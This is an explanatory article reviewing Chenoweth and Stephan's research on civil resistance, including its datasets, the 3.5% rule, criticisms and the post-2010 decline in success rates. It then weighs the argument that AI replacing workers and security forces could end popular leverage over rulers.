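# Chenoweth's findings on civil resistance and the argument that AI will end popular leverage over rulers

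## What Chenoweth and Stephan studied and found

Civil resistance is organised collective action by unarmed people, such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, outside normal political channels and without violence or the threat of it. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied whether it works better than taking up arms, a question that earlier scholars had mostly approached through single cases or a handful of them. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones had succeeded about twice as often. They followed it with a prize-winning book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011). They explained the difference by arguing that large numbers of people can withdraw the cooperation on which a ruler depends. Since 2025 several writers on artificial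 intelligence (AI) have argued that rulers who can replace workers, officials and soldiers with machines will no longer need that cooperation. How far the research bears on this argument depends on what Chenoweth and Stephan measured and how well their results have held up.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, had already set out the underlying idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), arguing that a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience. A ruler needs others to collect the taxes, run the railways and guard the prisons, and loses power if enough of them stop. Nepstad (2012), a sociologist in the same tradition, describes how a population can withhold its skills and labour through a general strike, and can weaken a ruler's ability to punish by encouraging mutiny in the security forces or by refusing to be deterred.

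Researchers use the term "pillars of support" for the groups whose work and obedience keep a ruler in power, such as soldiers, police, officials, workers and business owners. A loyalty shift, or defection, happens when one or more members of such a group refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. *How Can We Know When Popular Movements Are Winning?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2016) shows that the signs can be subtle, including officials who are slow to carry out daily orders and supporters who keep quiet when they would normally defend the ruler. Sharp's theory could not provide a success rate.

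### Counting campaigns

Chenoweth and Stephan counted campaigns, which they defined as series of connected mass actions with a stated political goal. Campaigns last from days to years and usually have recognisable leaders and a name, which separates them from riots and spontaneous outbursts. The dataset, called Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), consists almost entirely of campaigns with maximalist goals, which would change who rules by removing a government, ending an occupation or seceding. They chose these as a hard test, because scholars tended to associate such goals with violence. The American civil rights movement is therefore absent, and the results do not apply directly to campaigns for higher wages or a new law.

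Stephan and Chenoweth drew the nonviolent half of their dataset from the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements. They checked the cases against encyclopedias, case studies and a bibliography, and asked experts which conflicts they had missed. The violent half came mainly from existing lists of civil wars and counterinsurgencies, above all the Correlates of War data, which include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Few movements are purely violent or nonviolent, so Stephan and Chenoweth classified campaigns by their main method and counted those that committed a significant amount of violence as violent. Violence by the regime against protesters did not affect the label. A yes-or-no label can't fully describe cases like the African National Congress in South Africa, which used both methods over its history.

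To count as a success, a campaign had to reach its stated goal and have a discernible effect on the outcome. The Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation is not a full success in the data because the Allied victory ended the occupation. The article set a time limit of two years from the campaign's end, while Chenoweth and Stephan's *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (2011), the book's opening chapter, set a limit of one year from the peak of activity. Campaigns that won significant concessions short of the goal, such as limited autonomy or a share of power, counted as a "limited success". All others, including those still running in 2006, counted as failures.

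Under the article's criteria for success, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The advantage was large for campaigns to remove a government, slight for most territorial campaigns, and absent for secession campaigns, where none of the nonviolent ones succeeded and only four of the forty-one violent ones did. About one in four nonviolent campaigns failed outright.

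### From numbers to loyalty shifts

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation starts with four barriers to taking part (moral, physical, informational and commitment), which they argue are all lower for civil resistance than for an insurgency. A marcher does not have to be willing to kill or fit enough to fight, can find a public demonstration more easily than a clandestine cell, and can usually go back to work the next day. Nonviolent campaigns therefore draw more people and more kinds of people. In East Timor, the armed resistance to Indonesian occupation never fielded more than 1,500 fighters, while the later nonviolent campaign had tens of thousands of participants, including Indonesians.

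A large and varied campaign can disrupt more of the work that the state and the economy depend on, and it has more tactics to fall back on when one fails. It also includes more people whom soldiers and officials know. According to an account of the research in Pressenza, security forces are often reluctant to use violence against a crowd that may include their neighbours or relatives. Chenoweth told Terry Messman in an interview that a dictator may want to crush a campaign but needs the pillars of support to carry out the order, and that most dictators find it very hard to keep their security forces obedient indefinitely against sustained mass participation.

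A soldier who defects to guerrillas also risks being killed by the people he was recently fighting, a danger he does not face in joining an unarmed crowd. Stephan and Chenoweth therefore expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections. They also expected violent repression of unarmed people to backfire on the ruler by bringing more of the public into the campaign, turning away the ruler's own supporters and provoking condemnation abroad.

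Their tables support some of these steps much better than others. The largest estimate is for defection by the security forces, defined as large-scale breakdowns in the execution of orders, excluding routine individual desertion. Among campaigns that a regime met with violence, defections multiplied the ratio of successes to failures by 4.44. The multiplier was 46.51 for nonviolent campaigns alone and 2.10 for violent ones, though the estimate for violent campaigns was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

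Stephan and Chenoweth write that defections make success forty-six times more likely, but the figure multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), not the probability. Suppose that without defections one campaign succeeds for every four that fail. Multiplying those odds by 46.51 gives nearly twelve successes for each failure, so the chance of success rises from 20% to about 92%, leaving limited successes aside. This is still an enormous effect, but because the estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The data also record whether defections had happened by the end of a campaign but not when, and soldiers may well abandon a ruler who is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation for this reason.

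Nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected, although the theory suggests they should. Large-scale defections in the army or police accompanied about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may shift their loyalties when soldiers do not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. A campaign's size may matter more than its method. Levine's notes on *Why Civil Resistance Works* give the book's defection figure for the larger nonviolent campaigns as 60%.

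The 2008 article has no estimate for participation, but the book does. Dworschak (2023) re-ran the book's models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* and reproduced a coefficient of 0.39 on the logarithm of the number of participants. The coefficient rises to 0.52 when the model also allows for continent and decade, and both estimates are significant at the 1% level. If these are logistic regressions with natural logarithms, the lower coefficient means that a campaign ten times as large, in a country of the same population, has odds of success about 2.4 times as high. The caution about timing applies here too, because people may be more willing to join a campaign that seems likely to win.

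The evidence is weakest for backfire, the idea that repression rebounds on the ruler. In the article, regime violence had no significant effect on the outcome of either violent or nonviolent campaigns, and in the book's fuller models it goes with a markedly lower chance of success. The article did find that where regimes cracked down, the ratio of successes to failures was more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. Pressenza gives the success rates as almost half for nonviolent campaigns and 20% for violent ones. Repression seems to hurt campaigns in general but to leave nonviolent ones ahead of violent ones. It has backfired in some cases, but not on average.

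### The Philippines in 1986

One such case is the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines under martial law from 1972. Communist guerrillas fought him through the 1970s and spread to every region of the country, but they did not win over the army. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, soldiers who sympathised with the guerrillas had no guarantee of physical safety, and Marcos had little trouble getting his soldiers to fight.

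In 1983 a military escort killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport as he returned from exile. About two million people from all classes turned out for his funeral. The business community of Makati, Manila's financial district, began weekly demonstrations, and the Catholic hierarchy, which had worked with the regime while criticising it, started to denounce its abuses. In 1984 strikes shut down transport in the cities. The killing was meant to remove an opponent, but it drew in groups that had stayed out of the opposition or had cooperated with the regime, much as the theory of backfire describes.

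Marcos called an early presidential election for February 1986, confident that he could win or rig it. His opponent was Corazon Aquino, the widow of the murdered Benigno Aquino, and she told supporters that she would not tolerate violence. Joining the campaign was easy at this stage, and half a million volunteers trained as election monitors. When Marcos declared himself the winner, Aquino led a rally of two million people. The day after his inauguration, Filipinos stayed away from work, boycotted the state media and businesses owned by his cronies, and withdrew their money from banks the cronies controlled. Most of these acts did not require people to face gunfire, and together they affected Marcos's revenue and his cronies' profits.

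The decisive loyalty shift began as a coup plot inside the army. Disaffected officers around Juan Ponce Enrile, the defence minister, planned to attack the presidential palace. When the regime discovered the plan, the officers mutinied and barricaded themselves in two camps outside Manila, where General Fidel Ramos joined them. Archbishop Jaime Sin called on the public to support them, and hundreds of thousands of unarmed people, including nuns and priests, stood between Marcos's tanks and the mutineers. The troops retreated, and mutiny spread through the armed forces. On 25 February American helicopters took Marcos to a nearby air base on his way to Hawaii.

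The soldiers' refusal to advance through the crowd fits the theory well. Other parts of the case fit less well. The crowd did not cause the original plot, though it probably saved the plotters. Marcos agreed to leave only after the United States made clear that it would stop the aid he relied on. Foreign pressure therefore played a bigger role here than in the statistical results, where sanctions had no significant effect on the success of nonviolent campaigns.

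### Objections, replies and corrections

Critics have objected to the list of cases from the start. A peaceful uprising that the police broke up in a week may leave almost no record, so it is easier to miss than a failed one that killed thousands. Alexei Anisin wrote in a 2020 article that "a number of failed nonviolent revolutions are left out", along with many successful violent ones. Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier found thirteen missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

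Chenoweth and Stephan had conceded in the book that their data omitted campaigns that were crushed early, but answered that this is as true of armed campaigns and that expert review had helped them find failed campaigns. Dworschak reports that they also tested an extreme case by counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and that violent campaigns still did not succeed more often. The test compared only raw success rates and did not adjust for other differences between the campaigns. In a 2016 reply to Lehoucq, Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the dataset had omitted some cases, as first versions usually do, but noted that Lehoucq may have used different rules for including cases. Later versions have added cases. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced NAVCO 2.1, which covers 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013, corrects known coding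 errors and includes the Arab uprisings.

Dworschak tested how many failed nonviolent campaigns would have to be missing from the data to overturn the book's result. All the coefficients reproduced, but the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of the eight main models. The book prints three stars beside the effect in those models, and a footnote explains that they refer to nonviolence and participation jointly. In the most complete model where the effect of nonviolence was significant, it was significant only at the 10% level, based on the 134 campaigns with full data. Dworschak then added failed nonviolent campaigns to that model, drawing on 28 real ones that it had dropped for missing information and imputing the missing values. In most of 10,000 draws, adding a single failure made the effect no longer significant at the 10% level.

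This result is less damaging than it sounds because, as Dworschak also discusses, the model holds the number of participants constant. If nonviolence works mainly by bringing in more people, holding numbers constant removes much of its effect, and the theory would predict roughly the weak remainder that was found. With participation left out of the model, the advantage of nonviolence holds up better when failures are added, though some unmeasured cause might still account for it. Dworschak concludes that the book does not provide robust statistical evidence for the superiority of nonviolence, which is different from showing that civil resistance does not work. Popular leverage is the power people have over rulers because they can withhold something the rulers need. For that question, the association between numbers and success matters more than the comparison with armed struggle, and that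 association remained significant in the re-run models.

Another objection, made by Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley in 2018, is that many campaigns labelled "nonviolent" included riots or stone-throwing, so unarmed violence may deserve part of the credit. The original yes-or-no coding was too coarse to test this. NAVCO 2.1 records how widespread and intense any violence on a campaign's fringes was, and Chenoweth and Shay report that incidental violence by dissidents has become more common in recent campaigns. According to Commons Library's summary, Chenoweth's later work found that organised armed violence appears to lower an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances, while the effects of unarmed violence are ambiguous. These findings support a fair part of the objection. The comparison is most reliable between mostly unarmed mass movements and armed insurgencies, and it cannot show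 that strict nonviolent discipline is what makes campaigns succeed.

The hardest objection to answer is that movements may choose nonviolence where they already expect to win. If people march against weak or divided regimes and take up arms against ruthless ones, the choice of method would reflect the odds of success rather than change them. Some evidence counts against this. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) points to the book's finding that nonviolent campaigns did as well against more repressive regimes as against milder ones. But the earlier article had found that each step towards democracy on a 21-point scale raised a nonviolent campaign's chances by 23%. Comparing campaigns within one country helps a little, but in the Philippines the unarmed movement faced a weaker Marcos than the guerrillas had in the 1970s, because he was by then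 seriously ill and short of money.

Chenoweth and Stephan's statistical reply used instrumental variables. This technique relies on factors that push a movement towards one method but do not otherwise affect whether it wins, and it uses only the variation in method that those factors produce. Their factors probably do not meet that condition. Dworschak notes that they included measures of how democratic and how powerful the state was, either of which could affect the outcome directly.

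Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also judge the assumptions implausible and the resulting estimates unstable. They say the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that modest changes to the models undo the main finding, but they do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables in April 2026, then a working paper in August, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

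## The 3.5% rule and the later fall in success rates

The link between numbers and success became famous as the 3.5% rule, the claim that almost no government has survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5% of the population. Peak participation is the share of the country's population observed at the campaign's largest single event. That event is usually a demonstration, but the definition that Commons Library quotes also includes other forms of mass noncooperation and battles. For armed campaigns, Chenoweth counts the largest number of fighters.

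A movement does not meet the 3.5% threshold by adding together people who protest on different days. In *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, Tanner (2021) cites estimates that 15 to 26 million Americans joined the protests of 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd. That is well over 3.5% of the US population, but it is the total for a whole summer. The rule would not have applied even to a single march of that size, because it is based on the NAVCO data, which cover campaigns with maximalist goals, and the 2020 protests had no such goal.

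### From 5% to 3.5%

Chenoweth was revising an older claim. In *The 5% Rule*, a three-page note published in 1995, the American political scientist Mark Lichbach argued that 5% of a population could bring down a government, and that no opposition could mobilise more than that. The ceiling comes from the free-rider problem. Most people stay at home because they will enjoy the new government as much as those who risked prison for it.

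In a 2013 TEDx talk, Chenoweth said that researchers used to put the threshold at 5% of the population, but that "the number may be lower than that" (transcript on the subtitling site Amara). No campaign in the data had failed after passing 3.5%, and all that passed it were nonviolent. Tanner points out that the talk described the 3.5% as sustained participation, although Chenoweth had calculated it from single peak events. Popular accounts soon dropped other qualifications too. In *The '3.5% rule'*, a BBC article, Robson (2019) wrote that protests above the threshold "have never failed to bring about change".

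Chenoweth has offered reasons why so large a crowd should matter, beyond the disruption it causes. Many more people usually sympathise with the campaign than join the crowd, and the crowd's size may persuade people inside the regime that the campaign will win, so that they change sides while they can. These reasons are plausible, but they do not explain why the threshold should be 3.5% rather than 2% or 5%. In the models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book, the chance of success rises smoothly with the number of participants, and there is no point at which success becomes assured.

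A perfect record in a small number of cases also does not rule out a substantial failure rate. Suppose twenty campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as one in seven. With two failures among the twenty, it could be as high as about 28% at the same confidence level.

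Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the campaigns were independent. The successes above the threshold include the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic and the fall of communism in Albania. These happened within a few years of each other, while communist rule was collapsing across Eastern Europe, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes would be.

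A huge crowd may also be a sign that a regime is already failing, since people are more willing to march once the police hesitate or ministers start to resign. In a short 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth cautions that momentum, organisation and strategic leadership probably matter as much as size, and often come before it. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the threshold is not necessary for success, and two campaigns show that it is not sufficient either.

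### Brunei and Bahrain

The older exception is Brunei, a sultanate on Borneo under British protection, where by Tanner's account 4% of the population mobilised in 1962. That was only a few thousand people in a country of fewer than 100,000. They rose in December against the sultan and against a plan to join the new federation of Malaysia, and British troops flown in from Singapore defeated them within days. Because the rebels were armed, the case is an exception to the broadest form of the rule, which covers both armed and unarmed campaigns, but it is weak evidence about how unarmed campaigns fare.

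Bahrain is the more serious exception. The movement that began there in 2011 drew over 6% of the population at its peak and, according to Chenoweth's 2020 paper, "appears to have decisively failed". Most of the protesters came from the country's Shia majority, while the monarchy is Sunni. Saudi Arabia sent troops in March 2011 to support the king, but Bahrain's own forces did most of the clearing of the streets. The monarchy had recruited those forces largely from Sunni families and from Sunnis abroad, so few of the men facing the crowd, Saudi or Bahraini, were likely to have relatives in it.

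Chenoweth explains both failures by noting that they occurred in very small monarchies with powerful foreign backers. This explanation follows from what Chenoweth and Stephan had already argued, though it deserves some suspicion because it came after the failures and there are only two of them. If soldiers hold back because they know people in the crowd, a ruler who can call on soldiers with no such ties should be much safer. Bahrain is therefore an exception to the rule that supports the theory behind it. It matters to the argument about AI because the movement there was large and the security forces were still willing to act against it.

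Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) recounts Chenoweth's favourite example. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević step down, police ignored an order to fire. Some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the demonstrators.

### The rule as a target

The campaigns in the original data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and Chenoweth warns that it may not hold once movements treat it as a target. Before social media, putting several per cent of a country on the streets usually took months of recruiting, training and coalition-building, so a crowd of that size was evidence of that work. Organisers can now summon a crowd online, and may reach the same number without the organisation or public sympathy that used to come with it. Tanner quotes Chenoweth's warning that chasing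 the benchmark could produce "a loud but wildly unpopular minority".

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that launched in Britain in 2018 and spread to more than 60 countries, based its strategy partly on the rule. Its founders had read the research on social movements closely and concluded that mobilising 3.5% of the population in sustained protest would guarantee success. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, argues that this misused the evidence. The data consist mainly of campaigns against autocrats and occupying armies, whereas Extinction Rebellion wanted elected governments in liberal democracies to change their policies. Matthews thinks the mistake led the movement to concentrate on mass disruption in capital cities and neglect strategies that might have worked better.

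Matthews belonged to Extinction Rebellion in New Zealand and found only one significant challenge to the rule from inside the movement. To explain how a doubtful idea can spread, the article gives the example of American students in the 1980s who built replica shantytowns on campuses to make their universities sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic drew attention and many campuses copied it, but the universities where students used it divested more slowly than those where they did not. The example shows that activists can mistake publicity for results, and the 3.5% figure makes this mistake easier because attendance is simple to count. The example does not show that Extinction Rebellion's strategy failed.

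In the United States, the rule became a rallying point for the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Donald Trump. The Center for American Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, put the target at about 12 million people and called the rule a "motivational yardstick". It also treated all 323 campaigns in the first dataset as cases of transformative change, although most had not succeeded.

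Turnout has grown but remains well short of 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people. A count by data journalists put the June 2025 protests at 4 to 6 million people, or 1.2% to 1.8% of the population, and those of October 2025 drew nearly 7 million, about 2%. The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026) reports an estimate of 8 million, roughly 2.3%, for 28 March 2026. Even reaching 12 million would be weak evidence that the protests will succeed, because the United States holds elections, many of the protesters' demands concern policy, and the two known failures above the threshold are no guide to a country of more than 340 million people.

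### The decline since 2010

Chenoweth found the threshold in campaigns that ran up to 2006. Since then, civil resistance has become more common and less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) combined NAVCO with a second dataset and counted 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. These rates are almost the same as in the original study, but they average over a sharp change in the last decade.

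| Nonviolent campaigns | Before 2010 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New campaigns in the decade | 60 (2000–2009, the previous record) | 96 |
| Success rate | Above 40% from the 1960s, reaching 65% in the 1990s | Below 34% |
| Average peak participation | 2% in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s | 1.3% |
| Share with a violent fringe | 30–35% from the 1970s | More than half |

Armed campaigns did even worse, succeeding only 8% of the time since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns therefore went from being about twice as likely to succeed as armed ones to about four times as likely, even as both kinds succeeded less often. The start of the decline is less certain. Matthews reports that in the first dataset the success rate of nonviolent campaigns was still rising in the early 2000s, when it reached 70%, while in the later data it peaked in the 1990s. Average crowds were already shrinking in the 2000s.

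The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, states that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The success rate of nearly 34% is much higher, probably because the two figures measure different things. In NAVCO a campaign against a dictator succeeds when the dictator falls, even if a general takes over the following week. Removing a ruler has become harder, but it is still easier than establishing a democracy afterwards. The political scientist Larry Diamond used the stricter test of whether a country moved to democracy. According to Democracy Digest's *Why doesn't people power work like it used to?* (2020), he counted 20 challenges to autocratic governments since 2009, whether by mass protest or by an unexpected election defeat, and found that only Tunisia in 2011 and Ukraine in 2014 had passed this test, a failure rate of 90%.

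### Why more campaigns fail

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the fall in success rates mostly on changes in the movements. Campaigns had become smaller. At its peak, the average campaign of the 2010s drew about half the share of the population that the average campaign of the 1990s did. Movements also came to depend on marches, which people can organise quickly online, and neglected strikes and other kinds of noncooperation. Unlike a march, which shows a government that people are angry, a strike takes away something the government needs. When hospital workers in Hong Kong stopped work in February 2020 to demand that the border with mainland China be closed, the government shut all but three of its checkpoints.

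Violence at the fringes of movements has become more common too. Chenoweth argues that street fighting and similar violence give the authorities an excuse for a crackdown and make it harder for a movement to present its members as innocent victims. The harm to a movement is clearer for organised armed violence than for unarmed clashes. Digital organising helps movements gather a crowd at short notice, but it leaves them without the structures they need to negotiate or to keep going. It also makes it easier for the state to watch organisers, increasingly with AI.

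Governments can cause many of the same changes that are blamed on the movements. Police infiltrators provoke violence at the edges of a march, and arrests of organisers leave a movement with only the people who respond to a post online. Fear of prison keeps crowds small. Data on smaller and more violent campaigns cannot by itself show whether activists became worse at organising or their opponents became better at stopping them.

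The fall in success rates seems to owe less to greater brutality than to changes in how governments combined force with other methods. Peace Science Digest, summarising research that Chenoweth published in 2017, reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings of nonviolent campaigners had become rarer since 2007. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists Chenoweth's three groups of "politically savvy" responses: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and bolstering the government's public claim to legitimacy. The first aims to prevent the loyalty shifts on which Chenoweth and Stephan's account of success depends.

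Chenoweth has since put more emphasis on the role of governments in the decline. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth found little historical support for the idea that regimes had become tougher to defeat, partly because observers tend to call a regime weak only after it falls. Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan, for example, looked secure until a mass movement brought it down in 2019. But in a 2024 podcast interview, Nonviolent Action Lab's *Episode One*, Chenoweth said that both violent and nonviolent resistance were at a historic low because governments had become much better at holding on to power.

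By 2025 Chenoweth considered the decline in defections, especially by the security forces, the most significant change. Harvard Magazine reports that rulers have learned from cases like Serbia. They train soldiers and police to resist sympathy for a crowd, and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some also bring in help from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia. If this account is right, governments are curbing the defections through which large movements used to win, and a movement of a given size should now achieve less than it would have in 1990. Chenoweth suggests that movements try to win over business leaders and other groups whose loyalty is weaker, without concluding that numbers have stopped mattering. Chenoweth's research with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking indicates that choosing targets well can set off a series of defections even when few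 people take part.

Some of the decline could be a statistical effect. When 96 campaigns start in a decade instead of 60, more of them may be hopeless attempts that earlier activists would not have launched. Chenoweth doubted this, because armed campaigns had become less successful even as they became rarer. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because armed groups lost much of their foreign funding when the Soviet Union broke up, which may separately explain their decline.

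Success rates may also have fallen because the international environment changed. Autocrats who relied on Western aid once had to worry about how Washington would react to a massacre, but the United States has since retreated from promoting democracy. Chenoweth gave this explanation limited weight in 2020, noting that the United States had itself installed several dictators and that foreign patrons had usually mattered less than participation and defections. Patrons can still matter a good deal in a particular case, as they did in the Philippines in 1986. Activists now place more stress on the help that autocrats give one another. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* describes a meeting of 36 activists, scholars and donors who ranked cooperation between authoritarian governments among their five most urgent concerns, alongside divisions within their own movements and reliance on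 street protest.

Maksimovic and Raqib, who work with activists, argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) that the theory of nonviolent struggle is out of date but has not failed. In their account, governments modernised their repression while movements reduced a wide range of methods to street protest, "mistaking visibility for leverage". They want movements to rebuild noncooperation and to learn from one another how to counter the newer forms of repression. They say this gap helps explain why some organisers facing lethal force have taken up arms, even though armed campaigns still do worse. Chenoweth says that the average armed campaign has 23 times the death rate of the average nonviolent one.

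Maksimovic and Raqib also object to the way researchers measure success. Researchers who check only whether a leader fell in a particular round of protest will miss a movement that loses once, keeps its networks and wins ten years later. This is a reasonable complaint about NAVCO's one-year limit, but a study with a longer limit would also have to count the victories that were later reversed, and Diamond's figures suggest there are many. Maksimovic and Raqib's diagnosis of street protest is more persuasive, because a government can wait for a march to end much more easily than it can outlast a strike by workers it cannot replace.

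## The argument that rulers will no longer need people's labour and taxes

A strike puts pressure on a government only if the government cannot easily replace the strikers. The argument about AI is that machines will be able to replace almost anyone. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Rulers make concessions largely because they need people's work, taxes and obedience.
2. AI can supply the work and the revenue.
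3. AI can supply the coercion that soldiers and police now provide.
4. Withholding cooperation will then cost rulers little.

Popular leverage therefore ends. *The window for political revolution is closing soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that there may be no critical mass of people left that could overwhelm the system.

The first premise is close to Gene Sharp's view that a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience. The premise leaves out that rulers may also give way because they fear a revolt or because voters can remove them. The fourth step holds only if AI supplies nearly everything a ruler needs, because a ruler who needs people for even one vital job still has something to lose when they stop doing it.

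### Influence through being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two kinds of influence that keep institutions working in people's interest. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed. A state that depends on skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even without elections. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

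According to this argument, governments have always relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. If AI came to produce much of a country's output, it would also generate much of the tax revenue. The government would then gain less from good schools and lose less by taking rights away. Elections might continue while officials came to rely on AI to draft and carry out laws.

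This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that keep people in jobs AI does better will lose business to competitors, and governments will fear falling behind their rivals. Politicians may end up following AI advice that they cannot properly check. Kulveit and colleagues therefore worry about more than dictators, and a ruler who escapes the public's influence may not be in control either.

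The obvious remedy is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could prevent poverty but would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Their objection is strong where rulers can cut off the payments at will, but weaker where voters can still remove a government that tries to do so.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. They write that labour is most people's "main lever of power". AI that can do most paid work would therefore remove the first reason and weaken people's ability to make demands.

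Drago and Laine's model is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people. Many such countries suffer from the resource curse, meaning they tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives, because a government funded by natural resources earns little extra by building schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes some people to manage, whereas AI keeps improving and could eventually manage itself.

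Neither text cites Chenoweth. The passages on the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* draw on Charles Tilly's history of European states, Margaret Levi's work on taxation and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's work on rentier states. Drago and Laine rely mostly on research into the resource curse and on historical work about how technology changes societies.

Some writing that touches on AI uses research on civil resistance for other purposes. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) lists two of Chenoweth's books among its references, alongside work on facial recognition. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* discusses how AI might help such movements, and describes how successful ones attract people from all walks of life and win over pillars of support. The argument about lost leverage resembles Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation of why campaigns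 succeed, but its best-known proponents did not derive it from the two scholars' data.

### Oil states as a test

If rulers looked after people only because they needed their work and taxes, two autocrats with similar oil income should neglect their people to a similar degree. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had broadly similar income from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one ruler for decades.

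In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Sultan Qaboos expanded Oman's public services quickly, while President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage kept Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth for itself.

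Drago and Laine take this comparison from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2024), which attributes the difference to threats of revolt. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a left-wing insurgency in the southern region of Dhofar. Eibl and Hertog argue that threats to the whole political system push the rulers of oil states to buy off the population with welfare. They tested this idea on oil-rich and oil-poor countries around the world, using statistical methods to estimate how a country would have developed without such a threat.

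Eibl and Hertog's explanation weakens the first premise. Oman's government spent heavily on its people because it feared losing power, even though it had little need of their taxes. Agustina Paglayan likewise traced the growth of primary schooling largely to rulers' fear of disorder after internal conflicts, although Kulveit and colleagues cite her when they present public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. Machines that do all the work would not by themselves remove rulers' fear of disorder. The Omani rebels were armed, however, so the case does not show that strikes or demonstrations would have had the same effect.

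Drago and Laine know this research and give three reasons not to rely on threats of revolt:

- **The incentive remains.** A frightened ruler may pay for hospitals but would still prefer not to. This is true, but it matters little to the patients as long as the threat lasts.
- **Rulers can change their minds.** A government that has bought off its people could later return to repression. Oman's welfare state has nonetheless lasted for decades since the insurgency ended in the mid-1970s.
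- **AI may make revolt hopeless.** Surveillance could expose nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

The claim that revolt would be hopeless is the most important part of the argument, and it does not depend on labour or taxes. If rulers can still fear people whose work they no longer need, popular leverage will end only if AI also gives rulers the means to coerce them.

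Research on protest in oil states gives the analogy mixed support. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) reports that low levels of oil and gas revenue make nonviolent campaigns more likely to start, while high levels make them less likely. *Buying Quiescence* reports no association between reliance on resource income and mass mobilisation for democracy in 153 autocratic countries between 1971 and 2016. The two results may be compatible, because an effect that changes direction as revenue rises can cancel out in an average. The papers also measure different outcomes, the start of campaigns in one and mobilisation for democracy in the other.

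Oil money may matter more once people are protesting. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, argue that whether repression works depends on where a regime gets its income. They contrast Bahrain, where repression ended the protests of 2011, with Egypt and Tunisia, where it provoked a backlash. Bahrain's monarchy also had help from Saudi Arabia and security forces with few ties to the protesters, so this case alone cannot show how much its income contributed.

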